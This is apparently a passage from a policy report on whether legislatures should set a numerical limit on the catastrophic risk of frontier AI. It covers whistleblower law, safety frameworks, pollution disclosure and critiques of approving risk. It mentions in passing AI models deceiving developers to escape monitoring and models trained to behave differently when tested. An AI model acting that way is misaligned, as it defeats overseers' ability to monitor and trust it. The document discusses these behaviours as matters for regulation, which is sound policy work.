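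The nuclear limits were also part of a larger bargain. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability, but it also required private insurance and promised federal money for claims above the insured amount. Congress later made companies give up some of their usual legal defences in the most serious accidents, a category that did not include Three Mile Island. Ripple relied on this balance when he refused to let Illinois impose a stricter standard. If Congress gave AI developers a limit that overrode state negligence law without creating a similar fund, victims of a compliant developer could have no one to compensate them.

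## What a published number gives to whistleblowers

Negligence suits begin after people have been harmed. An employee who sees that a developer is taking too much risk could raise the alarm earlier, but may lose their career or a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

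That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these focus on illegal conduct, and nobody had yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate public disclosure if no such channel existed.

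A binding risk number might close part of this gap. Suppose an engineer believes that her employer's model creates a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster. If the law sets no limit, she is complaining that her managers are too willing to take risks, and they can honestly reply that they disagree. If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000, she is reporting a violation. She may be protected even if she is wrong, because whistleblower laws often cover mistaken reports that the employee had good reason to believe.

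Specific rules can help whistleblowers. By July 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI had complained to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from contacting regulators. No law limited the dangers that worried them, but federal rules prohibited companies from obstructing contact with the Commission.

### Whom SB 53 protects

California has since given some AI employees a right to report danger as well as illegality. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives this right to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone who tests models for biological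 dangers would be covered, but an engineer who helps train the model and happens to see the results probably wouldn't be. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees, although eight of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had left the company they were writing about.

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules. A developer violates those rules if, for instance, it ignores its own safety framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

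The employee can take the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but journalists are not on the list. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

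An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

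This rule about proof matters because the company's motive is often the hardest thing to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A risk number would not help to resolve a dispute like this, because it could show that an employee had reported illegal conduct but not why the company fired her.

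### The federal bill and European law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would not be limited to risk staff or to catastrophes. They could report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

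Whistleblowers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with the relevant authority. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

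The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Other federal legislation could weaken California's protections before anything replaces them. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition opposed any federal override of state AI laws because of the threat to whistleblowers. Trahan's office told Saxena that the House package containing the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" California's frontier safety law. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules, Californian employees could lose one of their two grounds for reporting, even if the law's employee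 provisions survived.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach within the directive's scope. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and the European AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists public disclosure as a protected channel.

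The directive has no general provision for reporting danger. A report must concern a breach of EU rules, which includes lawful conduct that defeats their purpose. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous would probably have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An official limit would make that argument much simpler.

### What a number adds when danger is already a ground

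Under SB 53, a member of a risk team can report a substantial danger even if the developer has broken no law. A published number could help that person judge whether a danger is "substantial", which is difficult because the probability of a catastrophe can be small and still be unacceptably high.

The law has long protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the likelihood of the harm matters, and that a danger does not qualify if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, had told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep people safe. She won her job back after years of litigation.

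A California court would not have to follow *Chambers*. If it did, a developer could argue that a 3 in 10,000 chance is improbable by any ordinary meaning of the word. The employee would answer that the court must also weigh the nature of the harm, and that thousands of people might die. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would give her a much better answer, because the legislature would already have decided that a smaller risk was too high.

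A published number would add even more protection for employees outside the risk team. SB 53 preserves their existing right under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code to report violations of the law, but its protection for reporting dangers doesn't cover them. An engineer outside the team who saw the test results would therefore have little protection if she reported a danger that broke no rule. If exceeding the number were illegal, she could report the same facts as a violation.

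Whistleblower protection also depends on which law, if any, sets the number. SB 53's protection for reporting violations covers only its own transparency rules, so it would not cover breaches of a limit in a different statute, although section 1102.5 would still apply. The Senate bill's protection for reporting violations covers only federal law, so it would not cover breaches of a Californian limit. A non-binding goal would give an employee no violation to report.

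### A file above the limit

Suppose an employee finds an internal risk estimate of 3 in 10,000 for a model the company is operating, and the legal limit is 1 in 10,000. She has reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the law, and her lawyer can show this with one document. The company might say the estimate was an early draft and that it later filed a figure of 0.8 in 10,000. Unless it had told her why the figure changed, her belief would still be reasonable. If the company lowered the figure without a good reason, she may also have evidence that it misled the state.

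George Galatis had a similar advantage at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 he was a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, when he found that workers routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move only a third. They also moved fuel before the required 250 hours of cooling had passed, in some cases only about 65 hours after shutdown. Galatis thought the extra heat might cause the pool's cooling system to fail.

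Because the requirements were numerical, anyone could compare them with the plant's records. Galatis didn't need a long technical argument to persuade a regulator that the pool would boil. But no one acted quickly. His managers resisted, and when he went to the NRC, he learned that some of its staff had known about the practice for years. Northeast Utilities asked the agency to change the licence so that workers could move the whole core. Galatis also said he was harassed at work.

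The case became a national scandal after *Time* magazine put it on its cover in March 1996. The reactor shut down for refuelling in November 1995 and never ran again, and in 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for violations at Millstone. The limits gave Galatis strong evidence, but he also needed a petition and a lot of publicity before the NRC enforced its own rules. SB 53 would not protect an AI company's employee for speaking to a magazine.

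### A file below the limit

The case is harder when the employee thinks an estimate of 0.8 in 10,000 is wrong. Suppose the company calculated it by multiplying a 2 percent yearly chance that a capable group attempts an attack, a 4 percent chance that the group defeats the model's safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that the attack then kills more than 50 people.

If the employee's own tests show that skilled users defeat the safeguards 12 percent of the time, the result rises to 2.4 in 10,000. She has measured something that the company assumed, so her belief that the risk is above the limit is probably reasonable. If she accepts the 4 percent but thinks the chance of an attempted attack is 6 percent, she also reaches 2.4 in 10,000. But unless she has intelligence about terrorist groups, this is one person's guess against another's, and a court might treat it as the kind of disagreement that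 the number was supposed to prevent.

The law can protect a whistleblower who is honestly mistaken. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a corporate fraud case, the U.S. Department of Labor's review board explained that a whistleblower must sincerely believe that a violation is occurring, and the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and information. The whistleblower does not have to prove the violation. An AI risk analyst could often meet this standard because specialists disagree widely about how to estimate catastrophic risk. The same disagreement also helps the company argue that its own estimate was reasonable, but that would not make the analyst's belief unreasonable.

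The whistleblower is in a worse position if the law applies the limit to the filed estimate, because a company that files 0.8 in 10,000 has complied and she can't report it for exceeding the limit. She would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had used the wrong method, concealed evidence or created a substantial danger. A legislature could help her by requiring developers to include all relevant test results and to revise the estimate when new evidence appears. Leaving out her 12 percent result would then be a violation in itself.

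Critics could add that the number makes it harder to warn about any risk below it. The developer would say that the legislature has accepted risks of up to 1 in 10,000, so an employee who complains about a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 is objecting to government policy. Under SB 53, the developer could also argue that a risk below the limit is not "material" and therefore not a catastrophic risk, so the danger ground would not apply.

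Another Californian law shows how compliance can count against an employee. It lets workers refuse to enter a workplace that they reasonably believe is unsafe during an emergency. Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, notes that the employer's compliance with safety regulations for that emergency is a "relevant factor" in deciding whether the belief is reasonable, if the worker knows the employer has complied. A judge could easily reason the same way about an AI developer that had stayed within its limit.

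In the well-documented case of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers warned about a danger that official limits allowed. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster joints, and recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA's general rules allowed launches in air as cold as 31°F and set no separate limit for the joints. A NASA manager objected that the engineers were trying to add a launch criterion the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove that the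 launch was unsafe.

An official probability might not have saved them either. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the law had capped the risk at 1 in 1,000, managers could have filed their own estimate and complied. A temperature limit for the joints would have been much more useful to Boisjoly that evening.

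Legislators can answer much of this objection by keeping danger as a separate ground and stating that compliance with the number does not make an employee's belief unreasonable. They could also require developers to keep reducing risk where practicable, even when it is already below the limit. An employee who saw her company reject a cheap and effective safeguard could then report a violation even at a risk of 0.9 in 10,000. But managers and journalists might still take her less seriously because the company was within the government's limit.

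### No file at all

If a company never estimates its risk, an employee has no figure to compare with the limit. She could make her own estimate, but she may know only one part of the system, and the company would dismiss her calculation as amateurish. Unless companies also have a duty to estimate their risk, a limit would therefore help employees least at the most careless companies.

Under SB 53, a large developer can write its framework and publish its assessments without calculating a probability. An employee who reported that the company had no estimate would therefore not be reporting a violation of the act, unless the company had promised an estimate in its framework.

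If developers had to produce a risk estimate before releasing a model, and before any dangerous internal use, a missing estimate would be a violation that employees could easily recognise. An employee doesn't need to understand biological risk modelling to know that her company released a model in March and had no estimate until June.

A published limit gives managers a reason not to write estimates down, because a whistleblower or a plaintiff's lawyer could use an internal figure above it. Managers could discuss probabilities only in meetings, or have lawyers commission the analysis and claim that it was confidential legal advice. The main answer to this problem is a law that requires companies to file an estimate and keep the drafts and test results behind it. These tactics then become riskier, because an employee can report the missing records.

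The company could still comply by writing a low estimate, and it might pressure the employees who produce it. SB 53 covers most of these employees, so they could report the pressure if they had reasonable cause to believe the estimate was misleading. Refusing to sign the estimate could be riskier than reporting it. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) a California appeals court held that they must show the activity would have broken the law. An analyst who refused to sign off on 0.8 in 10,000 might have to prove that signing was illegal, while one who reported the figure to the Attorney General would need only reasonable cause to believe it was unlawful. A law that relied on filed estimates should protect both analysts equally.

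## The number as a public standard for comparing developers

If the law required developers to publish their filed estimates, people outside the companies could use them too. A journalist, a pension fund or a member of Congress could ask every developer how its yearly risk of an event that kills more than 50 people compares with 1 in 10,000. An insurer could use the answers to set prices. For a policy that pays $1 billion after such an event, the expected payout is $100,000 a year for a developer at 1 in 10,000 and $300,000 for one at 3 in 10,000. Supporters add that a developer could not avoid the question by rewriting its safety policy.

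This argument depends on the estimates as well as the limit. If five developers announced only that they were below 1 in 10,000, nobody could tell which was safest.

### Thresholds that each company writes for itself

Outsiders currently have to compare safety policies that the companies wrote separately. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them, with names like "Preparedness Framework" and "AGI Readiness Policy". By METR's count, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

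Anterola and colleagues also compared how three companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. The table summarises that wording and adds each company's definition of the harm it wants to prevent. These definitions come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and, for Anthropic, from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Company and date of policy | Cyber threshold | Definition of severe harm |
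|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence; no figure |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

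Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model that automates attacks criminals can already buy cheaply might therefore cross OpenAI's "high" threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The definitions of severe harm differ even more. OpenAI's dollar figure is at least a hundred times xAI's $1 billion.

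Some thresholds also depend on what competitors have released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a framework, apparently Meta's, under which the company stops development only if a model can "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival releases an equally dangerous model, neither model uniquely enables the scenario. Two companies could then release models that each would have held back if it had been alone in the market.

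The companies also judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. In spring 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) found it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to determine the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They want independent bodies to help set industry-wide thresholds.

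### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit, tried to make the frameworks comparable in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by rating all twelve on 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and SaferAI describes them as aspirational.

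Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Cohere was last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so better alternatives to many of the weak provisions were already known.

These scores measure how much companies promise in writing, not how dangerous the companies are. SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The ranking also depends on the criteria. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

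A company can lower the standard after outsiders have started to use it. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Nobody could accuse xAI of breaking the final version by releasing Grok 4. The final version also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test xAI's safeguards. An approved risk number would prevent the kind of change xAI made to its thresholds, because the company could not delete a limit that a legislature had set.

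### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's policy had been the model for many of the others, and until February 2026 the company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. The stricter safeguards in the policy became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

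The revision also removed cyber operations. This was a smaller change than it might appear, because the previous version said that cyberattacks could pose serious risks but had not settled on a threshold or safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that cyber operations were only under "active assessment" and had never been a formal category. Although Anthropic dropped the subject from its voluntary policy, it still covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it published because SB 53 required it.

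Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise to pause was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They would rather have an honest statement of what the company will do than a promise it would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

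Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change, and only one of them supports a common risk number. The first is competition. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A limit that bound all of them would largely remove this reason, and Anthropic writes that third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its recommendations. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with a government agency able to act on the results. But common duties don't need to include a probability. A national limit would also leave out foreign companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not published safety frameworks when SaferAI did its rating.

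The second reason is uncertainty about what the models can do. In a post about the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its preset capability levels were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. A risk number would not resolve this uncertainty, because an analyst would need the same missing evidence to estimate the probability of an attack.

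Anthropic has also struggled to define one of its new thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company changed the definition in April and again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. It would not count if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant. OpenAI's equivalent threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024.

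Public standards can be too slow to change. A legislature that had adopted Anthropic's February definition might have taken years to replace it. A slightly outdated definition is often better for comparing developers than one that changes every few months, because outsiders can apply it to several companies and to the same company a year later. But it is worse than a changing definition if it misses the danger.

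### What pollution disclosure achieved

Public comparison helps hold developers accountable only if it changes what they do. The best-known evidence comes from the U.S. Toxics Release Inventory, which began in 1988. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that Congress created it after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, and made factories publish their toxic emissions every year. The inventory did not limit those emissions, but Congress hoped neighbours, consumers and activists would pressure the polluters.

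Reported releases fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1999, and some companies had a financial reason to reduce them. James Hamilton found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

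It is hard to say how much of the 43 percent resulted from disclosure, because governments were also tightening ordinary pollution rules. Research on petroleum refineries found strong evidence that their toxic emissions changed mainly as a by-product of rules for other pollutants. In Canada, which set up a similar inventory, traditional regulation accounts for most of the reported reductions.

Part of the fall may also not have been real, because factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, they found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings.

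The inventory counted pounds of chemicals, which is a poor measure of danger. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a chemical twenty times as toxic would report a 90 percent reduction while doubling the hazard. *Information Disclosure Policy* found that in states that passed on the data unprocessed, the number of pounds fell but the risk to health hardly changed. In states that processed the data, the health risk fell significantly.

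This suggests that a regulator should not just post developers' risk estimates on a website. One company might count only deaths from biological attacks while another includes cyberattacks, and some might report a median while others report a 95th percentile. If the law didn't standardise these choices, a cautious developer that reported 0.9 in 10,000 could look worse than a careless one that reported 0.2. Someone independent would have to recalculate the estimates with common assumptions and publish how much each result changed.

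### Who would act on the comparison

Disclosure also needs an audience with a reason to act. In 1998 the inventory added several industries, including fossil-fuel power plants, and many people learned that they lived near more pollution than they had thought. *Toxic Assets* found that median house prices in the affected areas fell 2 to 3 percent, although earlier research had found no such response. Home buyers could protect themselves by paying less or living somewhere else.

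In 1998 Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the grades had no discernible effect on illness. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie had earlier estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent, but Ho and his colleagues found that a salmonella outbreak before the policy began had distorted that estimate. So disclosure may achieve little even when customers see simple information just before they choose and can easily act on it.

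Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant. Customers of AI companies have less reason to act on a risk number, because switching to a safer chatbot gives them almost no protection from an attack by a terrorist who uses the other one. They might still switch out of principle.

Investors may not apply much pressure either. Their losses are limited to the value of their shares, while the victims of a catastrophe could lose far more than the company is worth. Investors might even prefer a riskier developer if it earned more. Insurers would have a stronger reason to examine the estimates if developers had to buy cover and the policies did not exclude catastrophes, because insurers would then pay for some of the losses. Legislators could tighten the law, and government departments could refuse to buy from a developer whose estimate was too high.

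The experience with AI so far is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, which suggests that developers respond to one another. But xAI weakened its framework while SaferAI was rating it. The company did not lose a licence or contract, or pay a fine, because of its bad score. Publishing an official estimate would probably not change much if a bad one had no such consequences.

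### Volkswagen and the problem of gaming

Critics can also object that a company under pressure to report a good number will improve the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. The cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

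Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, discovered the discrepancy when they drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed at or below the limit. After California officials ran further tests, regulators refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted installing the software. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

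Supporters of a risk number can reply that the fixed limit helped expose the deception. Without it, the researchers would only have shown that some cars were dirtier than others. Because every manufacturer faced the same limit, the researchers could show that the Volkswagens' emissions were far above what the law allowed in tests, and that another diesel car could meet the limit on the road.

The limit alone was not enough to prove the offence, though. American law separately banned software that switched off emission controls outside the test. European officials then tested cars only in laboratories, and in 2014 the council estimated that the newest diesel cars there emitted on average about seven times the limit on the road. Many manufacturers had designed cars that did well in the laboratory, so those cars could still pass the legal test. A numerical standard can therefore fail badly even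 when no one does anything as blatant as Volkswagen did.

Outsiders could check some parts of an AI risk estimate, such as how often attackers defeat the developer's safeguards. They could not test how likely a terrorist group is to attempt an attack, so a developer that wanted a lower total would have reason to make its optimistic assumptions there. The regulator could prevent this by giving every developer the same figure for attempted attacks and letting developers estimate only what outsiders can test.

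The law would also need a rule like the ban on the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. It could prohibit developers from training models to behave differently in tests and from testing a safer version than the one they release.

### Judging the government's choice of number

Comparing developers doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough. Five developers could all have risk levels around half the limit, with one slightly ahead of the rest, and the limit could be far too high.

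Publishing the limit lets people criticise it. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 2.5 million for an accident that kills 50 people. An AI limit of 1 in 10,000 for an event of that size would be 250 times as lenient, and it would apply to each developer separately. The government might answer that advanced AI brings larger benefits than a nuclear plant, or that a stricter limit would be impossible to verify. Voters could reject either answer, but they would at least know how much risk the government had accepted on their behalf.

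The public could also see if the government relaxed the limit. Suppose developers approached it and officials, perhaps under pressure from the industry, raised it from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Newspapers could report that the permitted risk had tripled. A regulator that only had to decide whether each developer's safeguards were "reasonable" could relax its standard by the same amount without announcing anything.

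## The charge that approval makes danger look legitimate

A voter who reads that the government permits a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of mass death might be appalled, or might assume that experts have looked into the danger and have it under control. Critics who speak of risk laundering expect most people to be reassured without good reason.

The charge combines three claims: approval moves moral responsibility for a disaster from the developer to the state, a precise figure makes guesses look like knowledge, and the companies that must obey the number have too much say in choosing it. A legislature could avoid some of these faults but not others. For example, it might choose a strict number without lobbying and publish all the uncertainty behind it, but developers might still feel that deaths from a permitted risk were somebody else's responsibility.

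### Beck on permitted harm

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made a classic version of the argument about responsibility in *Risk Society* (1986), his book on the hazards of modern industry. He argued that official "acceptable values" for toxic substances in air, water and food may prevent the worst poisoning, but also permit companies to poison people a little. Once a limit exists, he argued, everyone treats exposure below it as harmless, whether or not it is. Beck thought this replaced a simple principle, that people shouldn't poison each other at all, with negotiation over how much poisoning to allow.

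He also objected that regulators set a limit for each substance separately, although people take them in together. Separate limits for each AI developer would have the same defect, because the public would bear the risks from all the developers at once.

Applied to a risk number, the argument has three premises:

1. A law that forbids risks above 1 in 10,000 permits developers to impose risks below it.
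2. A developer that causes a disaster while acting within an official permission is less to blame for it.
3. The state takes on the blame that the developer sheds, because it gave the permission.

If all three are true, approval moves responsibility from the developer to the state.

The objection to the first premise is that developers already have this permission. No law in force caps the probability of catastrophe, so a developer whose models carried a 1 in 100 yearly chance of mass death might not be breaking any rule. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take away that developer's permission without giving any new permission to a developer at 1 in 20,000, which could already operate lawfully.

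Beck's defenders could answer that a legislature endorses a risk when it debates and then allows it, but not when it has never considered it. This is a fair point, though its force depends on the legal status of risks below the limit. British nuclear regulators call the risks between their two limits "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, and expect the operator to keep reducing it.

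The second premise is ethically doubtful. A driving licence permits a person to impose some risk on pedestrians, but it doesn't excuse her if she runs one over. Blame also isn't a fixed quantity to be split between parties. If a man hires a killer, both are fully to blame for the murder. The mock jurors in Viscusi's car-safety experiment didn't go easier on the company that had used the government's value of life.

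But permission can change how people behave, even if it doesn't excuse them. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers and came to see lateness as something they could buy. Fining late parents is different from setting a risk limit for AI companies, but the result makes it plausible that managers who now feel obliged to make a model as safe as they can would come to feel entitled to run a risk of up to 1 in 10,000.

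As for the third premise, a government that knows about a danger and could limit it already bears some responsibility for the result. Setting a number makes that responsibility easier to see. Beck's later work suggests a different worry, which he called "organised irresponsibility". After an AI disaster, the developer could truthfully say that it had met the limit, the regulator that it had applied the approved method, and the legislators that they had followed expert advice. This would be worse than shifting blame to the state, because voters can at least remove a government that accepts responsibility.

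The argument therefore gives good reason to fear that approval will make developers feel less responsible, and that the public will have trouble finding anyone who admits to being in charge. It doesn't establish that approval actually makes developers less responsible.

### Kaminski on the choice to regulate risk

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, makes a point related to Beck's in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*. She accepts that risk regulation looks like a good fit for AI, because the harms can be widespread, hard to trace to a cause and still in the future, and ordinary liability law deals badly with all of these. But she argues that risk regulation brings "policy baggage", meaning problems already known from other fields. Regulators who choose it also assume that companies will build and use AI systems, so they try to improve the technology and seldom ask whether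 anyone should use it at all.

Her longer article, *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), lists several of these problems. Risk regulation struggles with harms that people can't quantify, can present a policy decision as a technical one, and usually does nothing to compensate people who are injured. A limit on the probability of mass death could have all three faults. It would leave out every harm that isn't a death, turn a judgement about other people's lives into a number, and wouldn't by itself compensate victims.

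But officials can set a risk number without assuming that the technology will go ahead. If no safeguard could bring a model's risk below 1 in 10 million, a limit at that level would amount to a ban. It is unclear whether officials would ever choose such a limit. The 0.5 rem radiation limit is a discouraging precedent, because what was feasible for the industry helped determine what the public had to accept.

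The same disagreement runs through the current debate in Congress. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slower development, Greg Casar, the co-author of the bill to ban superintelligence, wrote in response, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. To someone who agrees with Casar, anyone debating 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 has already conceded that some risk is acceptable. Supporters of a number have to argue that the benefits of AI justify some risk of catastrophe, which they can't do by improving their estimates.

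### What the shuttle estimates show

Critics complain that precise figures disguise guesses. They argue that estimates of rare catastrophes depend largely on judgement and that people forget this when they see a number, so an approved number will make the public more confident than the evidence allows.

Their best example comes from Feynman's investigation of the Challenger accident. He found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

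The estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much. An engineer at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers said 1 in 300, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, and about 39 percent if it had been 1 in 100. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic at first. When NASA analysts reassessed the programme many years later with better methods and more data, they put the risk on the flights just before the Challenger accident at roughly 1 in 10.

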